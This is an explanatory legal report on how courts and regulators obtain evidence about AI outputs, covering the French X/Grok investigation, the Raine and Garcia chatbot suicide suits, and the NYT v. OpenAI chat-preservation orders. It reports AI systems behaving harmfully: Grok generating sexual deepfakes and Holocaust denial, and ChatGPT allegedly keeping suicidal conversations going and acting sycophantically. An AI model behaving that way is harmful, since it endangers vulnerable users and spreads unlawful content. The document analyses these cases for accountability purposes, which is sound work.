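In March, French prosecutors told the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, that someone may have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing. *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* (Petrequin, 2026) quotes their statement. The theory is unproven, and Grok's technical records would do little to prove it because it concerns what executives intended. But an American authority that opened its own case could demand internal messages under American law. France has also shared parts of its file with the attorneys general of California and New York.

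### What a search in Paris can find

After the February search, X said that prosecutors had "ignored the established procedural mechanisms" for obtaining evidence under international treaties. It accused them of pressuring American managers by targeting a French entity and employees who were "not the focus of this investigation". Cyber Daily's *Paris X office raided by French police, Musk summoned for questioning* (2026) quotes the statement at length. X did not say that its French office lacked the records, although the office may well lack most of the technical ones. The prosecutors hold that X must obey French law when it operates in France.

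X's treaty argument seems weak as an objection to the search itself, because France doesn't need another country's permission to search an office in Paris. The argument is stronger if officers used computers in that office to open files stored abroad. French law allows this, but if officers already know that the data is in another country, they must respect the international agreements in force. The main agreement is the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which both France and the United States have joined. It allows investigators to access data stored abroad without the other country's authorisation only if the data is public or if someone with lawful authority to disclose it agrees voluntarily. An employee who enters a password because an armed officer is present has arguably not agreed voluntarily.

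France had evidently also asked for help under the treaties by the time of the April letter, since the US officials were rejecting its requests. The reports do not give the dates of those requests. If France made them before February, X's complaint that prosecutors had ignored the treaties would be wrong.

A local office is unlikely to have model weights or complete inference logs. It may well have emails about French complaints, drafts of replies to the authorities, copies of internal policies and chat messages with colleagues in the United States. These records could show when staff in Paris reported the Auschwitz post, whom they told and what answer they received. The records would probably show less about why Grok wrote the post.

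A search can also help investigators write more specific requests. If an email names the team in California that sets the image filter and the repository where it keeps the settings, a judge can ask for the repository's contents between two dates. That request is much harder to reject as vague than one for "information about Grok's safeguards". Employees who testify as witnesses can provide the same kind of details.

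Investigators do not need X's help to collect some of the evidence. They can capture public posts themselves, and Hendrix points out that much of the evidence related to the charges is already public.

### Where data is stored and who controls it

In the best-known dispute about data stored abroad, American investigators wanted data held in Europe. In December 2013, a US judge issued a warrant in a drug investigation for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft handed over account information stored in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States, so no search would take place in Ireland.

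An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but in March Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers of communications and cloud services to produce users' data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot.

The Act therefore lets American authorities obtain a French user's data from a server in Dublin if an American provider controls the data, but it gives French authorities no equivalent power over a server in California. France can apply the same reasoning under its own law by demanding data from any company that serves users in France. Belgium did this to Yahoo, which had refused to identify the users of some email accounts and argued that Belgium should ask the United States. In 2015 Belgium's highest court upheld a fine against Yahoo because it actively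 offered its services in Belgium.

Control also matters within a group of companies. If a French subsidiary can't open a file that its American parent holds, ordering the subsidiary to produce it may lead only to a fine. The server's location is a weak reason for a subsidiary to withhold a file that its own staff open every week.

### The routes to evidence abroad

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Time |
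|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Criminal prosecutors and judges, usually through their justice ministry | Almost anything, including messages, company files and testimony | About ten months on average for requests to the US, according to a White House review group in 2013 |
| Direct request to a provider | Police, prosecutors and judges | Mainly data that identifies or locates a user | No reliable deadline if the provider is abroad |
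| CLOUD Act agreement | Authorities in countries that have one with the US, such as the UK and Australia | Users' messages and account data, for serious crimes | The order sets it |
| EU production order (e-Evidence) | Criminal judges; prosecutors for some data | Users' account data, traffic data and content | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |
| Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention | Criminal authorities in countries that have ratified it | Account data directly from a provider; traffic data through the other state | 30 days for a direct request |
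| Regulator's information request | The European Commission and national regulators | Mainly a company's own documents, data and explanations | The regulator sets it |

X accused prosecutors of ignoring the mutual legal assistance process. Under this process, a French judge writes a request, the justice ministry sends it to the Office of International Affairs, and American lawyers check it against US law and the treaty between the two countries. If they accept it, a US prosecutor takes it to an American court. The court can use an ordinary subpoena to make a company hand over its own files, but the content of private messages generally requires a warrant based on probable cause, which is a stricter standard. Mutual legal assistance is the only criminal route in the table that clearly covers a company's internal records, but the US can refuse a request if it considers that the request concerns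 a political offence or would harm its essential interests.

Requesting evidence from another country can also take longer than a provider keeps its logs. If the provider deletes a log after 30 days and the process takes ten months, the log will be gone about nine months before the process ends unless someone has preserved it. The Budapest Convention lets countries ask each other to preserve data for at least 60 days while they prepare a full request. Once the request arrives, the data stays preserved until the other country decides whether to grant it, so a refusal can leave the provider free to delete the data. The Commission's separate order to retain Grok records would have offered some protection after the April letter.

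French prosecutors received new instructions on requesting data directly from providers a week before Musk's interview date. Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire relative à l’accès aux données détenues par les fournisseurs de services* (2026) tells them to send such requests to foreign providers whenever an investigation needs data that identifies or locates a user. If they need content, they may use surveillance powers or ask the provider to hand it over voluntarily, and turn to mutual assistance if the provider refuses. Kodex, a private platform, forwards voluntary requests to many companies, including OpenAI. However, American law generally prohibits communications providers from giving message content to a foreign government, so a willing provider may be unable to comply lawfully. The law is less restrictive about account data.

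The circular also tells prosecutors to keep sending requests to providers that never answer, because this helps show which companies cooperate. It suggests that a provider's managers could be prosecuted for complicity in the underlying crime or for administering a platform that enables illegal transactions. The circular doesn't name X, but the second offence is among those listed in the X case, and prosecutors say that X failed to supply basic subscriber information in several hate speech and antisemitism cases. A refusal can therefore become evidence of bad intent, although a single refusal on legal advice is much weaker evidence than years of silence.

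A CLOUD Act agreement would let French prosecutors send French orders directly to American providers, without going through the American government for each request. British police can already do this under Britain's agreement, as long as the order concerns a serious crime and does not target an American or anyone in the United States. The EU began negotiating an agreement in 2019, but the French circular of April 2026 still directs prosecutors to voluntary disclosure and mutual assistance. An agreement might not help prosecutors get evidence about Grok's Holocaust denial, because the Act forbids foreign governments from using these orders to infringe freedom of speech.

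The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, makes a bigger difference. A judge in one EU country can send an order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider must comply wherever the data is stored, and national penalties for ignoring an order can reach 2% of its worldwide turnover. A separate order can require the provider to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30. Prosecutors can order basic account data themselves, for any offence, but an order for content must be issued or approved by a judge. The French case now has investigating judges who can do this.

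An e-Evidence order can obtain content only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, or for certain listed crimes such as child sexual abuse. Publishing a sexual deepfake online carries a maximum of three years in France, which just meets the threshold. Holocaust denial carried a maximum of one year when Grok posted about Auschwitz. A judge could therefore order X to hand over private prompts behind the deepfakes, but probably not those behind the Auschwitz reply, which in any case followed a public exchange. X could object that American law forbids it to disclose the content, and a French court would then have to weigh the conflict.

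The Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2022, would let a French prosecutor request account data directly from an American provider. If the provider didn't respond, France could ask the US government to enforce the request. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect and would bind only the countries that have ratified it. The French circular cites the original convention but doesn't mention the protocol.

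### Users' messages and the company's own files

Most of these routes exist to obtain data about a suspect who used a service. An e-Evidence order works well for police looking for the person who asked Grok to undress a classmate, because they need an account name, an IP address and the text of the request. An investigator who wants to know why Grok complied needs the system prompt, the classifier configuration, the test results and the launch approval. The company wrote those records itself, and they are not communications between users.

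The American ban on disclosing message content generally doesn't apply to such records, so X could lawfully choose to give a French judge its filter settings. The e-Evidence Regulation also fits these records poorly, because its data categories are built around the users of a service. Its definition of content data is broad enough that a judge might try to order a company to produce them, but the company would probably contest the order.

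Some records, such as moderation logs, combine the company's scores and decisions with users' words and account numbers. An investigator who needs only the scores, categories, actions and times can request those fields without the text. This avoids much of the legal difficulty, but without the text nobody can check whether the scores were sensible.

A regulator doesn't have to prove a crime, and one with powers like the Commission's is usually better placed to get the company's own files. However, regulators normally can't use mutual legal assistance. The agreement between the EU and the United States covers them only if they expect the case to lead to a criminal prosecution. Civil courts can also order disclosure. In September 2025 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld broad transparency obligations for X in a dispute with press publishers, according to DDG's *Neighbouring Rights for the Press*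 (2025).

Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, argues that the outcome in Paris matters less than it seems, because the EU's regulatory powers remain even if prosecutors can't prove a crime. This seems right for technical records but is less convincing for individual responsibility, because the Digital Services Act penalises companies, and only a criminal court could convict an executive.

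### A request for a classifier configuration, step by step

Suppose an image generator on a large platform produced illegal pictures in March, and the European Commission wants the classifier configuration in use at the time. The file is on a server in Oregon, the engineers who edit it are in California, and the subsidiary that provides the platform in the EU is in Dublin.

1. The Commission addresses the request to the Dublin subsidiary, because that company owes the duties under the Digital Services Act. If the platform were too small for the Commission's direct supervision, the Irish media regulator would normally lead. A French regulator would then have to ask its Irish counterpart, which has up to two months to reply.

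2. It first orders the subsidiary to preserve the relevant records, and names the parent company's systems in the order. A configuration file may change every week, and a system that overwrites old versions could destroy the March settings while lawyers argue.

3. It describes the records by what they do. "The safety settings" could mean almost anything. A better request asks for every version of the categories, score thresholds and actions that applied to image requests from EU users between 15 February and 15 April, with the author, approver and deployment time of each change. It also asks for the original files with their hashes, and for a list of any rules that could override them.

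4. It issues the request as a formal decision with a deadline, so that it can fine the company for ignoring it.

The subsidiary might reply that the file is in the United States. The Commission can answer that it asked for the information, and that the server's location is irrelevant if the subsidiary can get that information. If the subsidiary then says that only the parent has access, the Commission should ask for the login permissions of staff in Dublin, the service contract between the two companies, and examples of other documents the parent has supplied. The subsidiary's own risk assessment may be the most useful evidence. If the subsidiary told the Commission last year that its image filter was effective, it either had access to information about the filter or made that claim without any.

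The company could also claim that the settings are a trade secret. The concern is legitimate, since publishing the exact thresholds would help people evade the filter. This is a good reason for the Commission to keep the settings confidential and restrict who can read them, but not for the company to withhold them from the Commission.

If the subsidiary still refuses, the Commission can fine it or inspect its offices in Dublin, where officials can copy records and demand explanations of the company's systems. The Commission can also send the request to the parent, though it would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the EU. An American court might also help. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges may, but need not, order a company to produce documents for use in a European Commission proceeding. The Commission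 had told the Court that it did not want this help.

When the file arrives, the Commission has to check that it is the right version. Suppose the file sets the blocking threshold for sexual images of minors at 0.6. The Commission can ask for the moderation log for the same dates, without images or prompts, and look for delivered images that scored above 0.6. If the log shows that the system delivered 40 images with scores between 0.6 and 0.8, the company may have sent the wrong version, or another rule may have overridden the threshold. The company would then have to produce the deployment log and explain those 40 images.

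## Suicide cases against chatbot companies: conversation and moderation logs

A moderation log can also help show what a company knew about one user. Matthew and Maria Raine rely heavily on this kind of evidence in their lawsuit against OpenAI. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but never stopped a conversation. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It has not published its own log of what its classifiers did at the time, and that log could settle several of the factual disputes.

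### The chats and the scores

The Raines found the conversations by searching Adam's devices after he died. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm Edelson PC filed in October 2025, contends that OpenAI's role would otherwise have stayed hidden. A family that cannot unlock a phone, or whose child deleted the chats, has to ask the company for them.

OpenAI objected that the family had quoted the chats selectively. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. The public dispute is therefore mostly about context, which a court can address by reading the whole record.

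The Raines' complaint gives more detailed moderation figures than most. They allege that the system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Just under half of these (181) scored above 50% confidence, and 23 scored above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. However, the last photograph Adam sent, which showed how he planned to die, scored 0%. That score supports a claim that the classifier was defective, but makes it harder to argue that it recognised the danger that night.

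The Raines do not explain how they obtained the scores. Tech Policy Press quoted the same figures from the original complaint of August 2025, and plaintiffs do not normally have a company's internal records when they first sue. OpenAI offers developers a moderation tool that scores text and images, and the complaint attributes the photograph's score to this tool. The family's lawyers may well have run the chats through it after Adam's death. If so, the figures show that OpenAI's technology could detect the danger, but not that it did so in real time, as the Raines allege, because ChatGPT may have used a different version of the classifier or different thresholds.

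According to the Raines, no safeguard ended a conversation or alerted Adam's parents. They point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, and that it once refused to make Adam a picture of a public figure. These refusals are good evidence that OpenAI could block a request from his account, but weaker evidence that ending a conversation about suicide would have been as simple or as safe.

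OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. According to Insurance Journal, it said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's account, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company also argued he had misused the product.

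Both sides' counts could be correct. An investigator would want to know whether the referrals followed the most dangerous messages and whether they became rarer over time. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a total of 100 referrals could include many in the autumn and few in April.

### The changes to ChatGPT's written rules

The amended complaint added a history of OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT's behaviour. Ostrovsky (2025) reports that the family's lawyers used this history to change their theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

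| Date | What the cited rules told ChatGPT to do about self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources; do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 | Take "extra care" and try to prevent imminent harm; do not encourage or enable self-harm; never change or quit the conversation. The list of disallowed content no longer includes self-harm. |

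These are dated documents that OpenAI wrote, so they are strong evidence of what the company wanted ChatGPT to do. The Raines may overstate the earliest one, though, by describing it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. A user who says he feels suicidal is not obviously asking for content that promotes or depicts suicide. The complaint also gives two dates for the end of the refusal rule, May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another.

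The revised rules do not prove that ChatGPT's behavior changed. OpenAI would have had to train or instruct the model to follow the new text, and only the company's training records and deployment logs can show when it did so. The Raines allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, after OpenAI revised the rules in February. The revision could have contributed, but his worsening condition could also explain the increase.

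The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o became "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was referring to the sycophantic update released on 24 April, 13 days after Adam died. The update could not have affected his conversations unless he was among its early testers, and OpenAI's records would show whether he was.

The test results are more useful to the Raines. The family cites OpenAI's report on GPT-5, a later model, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of self-harm instructions. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o with multi-turn conversations, the score fell to 73.5%. The Raines infer that the company had originally relied on single questions. If that is right, the original tests did not reflect how Adam used the product. But the comparison dates from August 2025, and the case for intent depends on what OpenAI knew before April of that year.

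OpenAI may have adopted the new rules because it thought a flat refusal would leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. The Raines say the company wanted to keep people using the product. Drafts of the rules, advice from clinicians and messages among the staff who approved the change would help a court decide between these motives.

### What a moderation log adds to a transcript

The invented log below covers one user over a month. All scores are for self-harm, and the company changes its review rule between the third and fourth entries.

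| Time of message | Score | Rule in force | What the system did | When an employee opened the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 21:14 | 0.42 | Record scores above 0.3 | Recorded the score | Never |
| 3 March, 21:31 | 0.93 | Show a helpline above 0.9 | Showed a helpline | Never |
| 9 March, 02:05 | 0.96 | Send to a reviewer above 0.9, except for self-harm | Recorded the score | Never |
| 20 March, 23:40 | 0.97 | Send to a reviewer above 0.95 | Sent the chat to a reviewer | 22 March, 10:12 |

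In a transcript, the messages of 3 March at 21:14 and 9 March might look alike, since ChatGPT continued the conversation after both. The log shows that one message scored low, while the other scored high but a rule prevented anyone from reviewing it. The configuration history should identify who at the company wrote the exception for self-harm and when. On 20 March the system worked as intended, but the chat waited more than 34 hours for a reviewer.

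Rules like that exception are realistic. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (Edwards, 2025). Under that policy, OpenAI would not have called the police even if its classifier had been perfect. This does not show that the policy was unreasonable, since police visits can also endanger people in crisis.

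Each entry should record when the user sent the message, when the system computed the score, and which version of the classifier it used. Companies sometimes run a new classifier over old conversations, and a score computed in June for a message sent in March would be no evidence of what the company could have known in March. Without these details, a company's log could have the same weakness as the scores in the Raine complaint.

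### Why a flag does not prove that a person knew

A classifier can score a message without anyone at the company reading it. To prove that an employee knew about the message, an investigator needs a record that someone opened the chat, such as a reviewer's decision, an access log or an email.

False positives explain why companies leave most flags unread. The Raines cite OpenAI's claim that its moderation tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Suppose this means that it catches 99.8% of the messages that contain signs of suicidal thinking and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contain such signs. In a million messages, the classifier would then correctly flag 499 and wrongly flag 1,999, so four flags in five would be false. (Overall accuracy is a poor measure for something this rare. A classifier that never flagged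 anything would be 99.95% accurate.)

ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At these rates, the classifier would produce about 6.2 million flags a day. If one person could check 500 a day, OpenAI would need more than 12,000 reviewers working daily to check them all. A single flag is therefore very weak evidence that anyone knew of a danger.

Hundreds of flags on one account are much stronger evidence that the danger was real. Even if Adam had sent 30,000 messages, a false positive rate of 0.2% would produce only about 60 false flags, and the family alleges 377. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they often are not. Someone writing a novel about suicide could set off the classifier every day for months. But the number of flags would have been a good reason for a reviewer to look at the account, and the reviewer could probably have distinguished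 Adam from a novelist within minutes.

To learn how many accounts looked like his, a regulator could ask OpenAI how many had at least 20 self-harm flags in a week in early 2025, and whether the company had ever counted them. If there were a few thousand, reviewing them all would have been practical, and a decision not to would be hard to defend. OpenAI would have a better excuse for leaving most of them unread if there were a million, though it could still have automated a response.

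The Raines do not have to prove for every claim that the company actually knew of the danger. For negligence, it can be enough that the company should have known. Their strict liability claims concern the product's safety, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes their argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Moderation flags that nobody read help with both kinds of claim. The allegation of intentional misconduct needs evidence about what people at the company knew or intended.

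Some of the other cases against OpenAI also depend on this distinction. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what a gunman at Florida State University was planning. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned an account belonging to the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and that it had considered telling the police, so investigators in that case don't need to infer from a score that somebody knew.

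Another group of users alleges that outside contractors read millions of ChatGPT conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If the users are right, there may be more evidence of what people knew about the conversations than the Raines could see from Adam's devices. The contractors' records would then be worth requesting too, since the contractors may have their own retention periods.

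### Where the Raine case stands

The case has not reached trial. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge combined it with eleven others for joint management. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it, according to the order (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The judge paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over and barred discovery motions in the meantime. The parties still had to negotiate in good faith over any incomplete answers to earlier requests.

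In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four private suits filed on 14 October that the lawyers expect to join the group of cases. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits the same day, mainly alleging that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Florida had sued in June.

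The delay is hard on the Raines, but joint management could improve the evidence. A single request for OpenAI's thresholds and review rules can serve every family. Experts could also compare different users' logs to check whether similar scores led to similar actions.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes safety notifications for parents, under controls the company introduced in September 2025, and a planned feature that would alert a contact chosen by an adult user. These features show that OpenAI can send someone a warning about a user, but not whether it could have done so in April 2025. California law generally prevents plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove negligence, but its courts have allowed such evidence in strict liability cases.

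### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after long conversations with the service's chatbots. Garcia's lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company.

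Her complaint reproduced parts of the chats and argued that the product's design had made her son dependent on it. The complaint had no equivalent of the Raines' table of scores, so evidence about detection would have had to come from the company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* notes that the judge rejected the company's free speech defence but left open whether the company could raise it again later in the case.

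The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. A settlement can compensate a family much sooner than a trial, but it ends discovery, and any moderation records the companies had not yet produced may never become public.

### What the Federal Trade Commission demanded

A government agency can seek the same records without waiting for a family to sue. On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about their companion chatbots. It asked how each company:

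- tests and monitors its chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, before and after release
- processes users' messages and generates replies
- designs and approves chatbot characters
- makes money from users' engagement
- enforces its age limits and other rules
- informs users and parents about risks
- uses or shares personal information from conversations

The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require written reports for a general study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. This works well for comparing how seven companies handle the same danger, but less well for establishing what happened to one child, because a company can describe its monitoring accurately without handing over the log entries for that child's account.

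CBS News's October 2026 report, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, describes a consumer protection investigation that began that summer. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC has not published the full text of its demands, so it is unclear whether they cover individual users' moderation logs.

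Testimony could be particularly useful for establishing what the company knew. An executive can explain who received the weekly counts of flagged users, whether anyone proposed adding reviewers and, if the company refused, why. The FTC can then compare those answers with the documents. It is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so it would not need to prove that a chatbot caused a death.

### Who keeps the evidence when a company is sold

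Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after its settlement with Garcia. The company's assets included millions of users' conversations, which a buyer might want. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, according to TechSpot's November report, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The sale still needed the court's approval on 5 December. Character.AI announced that the service will continue and that users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

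Keeping children's conversations from a new owner is sensible, but it leaves the records most relevant to lawsuits over children with the old company, which will have no chatbot to run and perhaps no engineers. "Not transferred" could mean that the company stores the data securely, deletes it, or leaves it in a cloud account that is eventually closed for nonpayment. Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended chats in November 2025, so most of the relevant conversations are already more than a year old.

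US bankruptcy law does not fully solve this problem. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company, though governments can generally continue to enforce consumer protection law. The bankrupt company must still keep evidence for cases it knows about, but the threat of a fine does little to deter a company with no money. A buyer usually takes the assets free of the seller's liabilities and, unless the sale terms require it, may have no duty to preserve records for lawsuits it is not part of.

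The sale could also split the evidence. The children's conversations would stay with the old company, while the models and classifier configuration that produced them would probably go to the buyer. The buyer may soon replace those models and that configuration. Google may also have some early records, since it hired Character.AI's founders in 2024 and licensed the company's technology.

If a child gave a false birth date, Character.AI may treat the account as an adult's, so the data could go to the buyer despite the exclusion. A parent looking for the chats might then have to ask two companies, neither of which is sure it has them.

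The bankruptcy court could deal with most of this before the sale closes. It could order the old company to give an independent custodian a sealed copy of the minors' chats and their moderation logs, with hashes, and set aside part of the $32 million to pay for storage. It could also make the buyer keep the old model versions and classifier settings for a fixed period and let investigators use them. A court has already ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT chats, in The New York Times's copyright case. The attorneys general could support such an order without giving up their objection, because the custodian would only store the chats until a court decided who could read them.

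## The New York Times v. OpenAI: an order to keep every chat

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on millions of Times articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. The Times wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of copying, not of danger to users. Other publishers also sued, and a federal court in Manhattan handles the cases together. In May 2025 a judge there ordered OpenAI to stop deleting chats, including those users had asked it to delete.

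Although a copyright case does not decide who is liable for a harmful output, the judges had to consider whether the chats people delete differ from the ones they keep, and whether that justifies keeping chats that users want deleted. A regulator investigating abusive images would face the same questions, and people who make such images have a much stronger reason to delete their chats than people who use a chatbot to read a newspaper without paying.

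### Why the court wanted the deleted chats

OpenAI normally keeps a consumer's chats until the user deletes them, then purges them within 30 days. In January 2025 the publishers asked for an order to preserve everything. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would, and the publishers had sent her figures suggesting the deletions were significant. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if privacy laws required deletion.

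In her *Order* of 16 May, Wang refused OpenAI's request to reconsider and explained her concern more fully. She described a hypothetical user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete all their searches. If many people did this, the remaining chats would understate the copying. Suppose users delete 10% of chats, and an article is copied in 0.001% of the kept chats and 0.01% of the deleted ones. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.001% + 0.1 × 0.01% = 0.0019%, nearly twice the rate in the kept chats. A larger sample of kept chats would not correct this error.

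In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had no evidence that anyone deletes chats for this reason, and that the tens of billions of chats it already kept were enough to sample from. It argued that the order would take months of engineering work and break its promises to users, who confide in ChatGPT about their relationships, money and business secrets. It also said that it had told the Times about its deletion practices in February 2024, and that the Times did not object for ten months. An investigator who receives such a notice should object immediately.

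OpenAI's objection was stronger for its programming interface (API), which businesses use to build its models into their own products. API logs expire after 30 days whatever they contain, and customers can't choose which ones to delete, so the deleted logs should be typical. But if all the logs expire, none older than 30 days are left to sample.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. That is a low standard, but the claim can be tested. Wang had already told OpenAI to compare samples of deleted and kept chats. At the rates in the example above, 200,000 deleted chats would contain about 20 copies and 200,000 kept chats about two, a clear difference. The publishers'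 brief includes the actual results, but they are blacked out in the public version (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

### What the order covered and how it ended

The order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and to most business use of the API, according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) by Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, as were businesses with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that Wang assured OpenAI at a hearing on 27 May that the order was "not forever". She set no end date.

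OpenAI put the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. Its June objection describes the preserved data as text prompts and outputs. That may be enough to find a copied article, but someone investigating a harmful output would also want uploaded and generated images, classifier scores and the system prompt. An order about harmful outputs should therefore list the fields to preserve. OpenAI had also told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs, so the investigator should ask for an employee who can explain them.

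The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended the arrangement with both sides' agreement. OpenAI could resume ordinary deletion as of 26 September. It still had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to almost 90 web domains listed by the publishers, wherever the users were. This order is much narrower than the original and would suit an investigator who already knows which accounts to suspect.

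Lightcap's statement, updated that month, describes the remaining material as limited user data from April to September 2025. The data probably starts in April because OpenAI had not yet permanently erased the chats users deleted that month when Wang issued the order. OpenAI said it would not give this data to the Times or the court "at this time".

### The dispute over 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to examine older chats. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample left out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, so it could not be used to answer Wang's question about what users delete.

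The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats were relevant to their claims. A sample of 20 million would then contain about 200 to 1,200 of them. OpenAI's proposals for sampling relied on Cochran's formula, which gives the sample size n needed to estimate a rate p within a margin e:

n = z² p(1 − p) / e²

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With a sample of 20 million, the margin of error is about 14% of the rate if p is 0.001%, and about 6% of the rate if p is 0.006%. Either would be precise enough to show roughly how often ChatGPT copied articles, provided the sample was random.

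OpenAI did not want to hand over all 20 million chats. In December, OpenAI (2025) told Judge Stein that it had offered to search for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) from the publishers' articles and produce only the matching chats. For the rest, it would provide classifier labels showing what people used ChatGPT for. It said that removing names and contact details would still leave medical details, finances and trading strategies in the text. It also noted that after America Online released the search queries of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also complained that Wang had protected the Times's own AI chat logs from disclosure, but not those of people with no part in the case.

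Wang had found in her *Order* of 7 November that de-identification and the existing confidentiality order protected users adequately. In December she added that chats without copied articles were relevant too, because OpenAI's fair use defence relied partly on ChatGPT's other uses. Judge Stein affirmed her rulings on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. He considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that in a wiretapping case OpenAI had cited, because ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He also found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

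The order to produce the chats did not immediately give the publishers usable evidence. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per chat. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The publishers alleged that OpenAI had blacked out their website addresses, according to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*.

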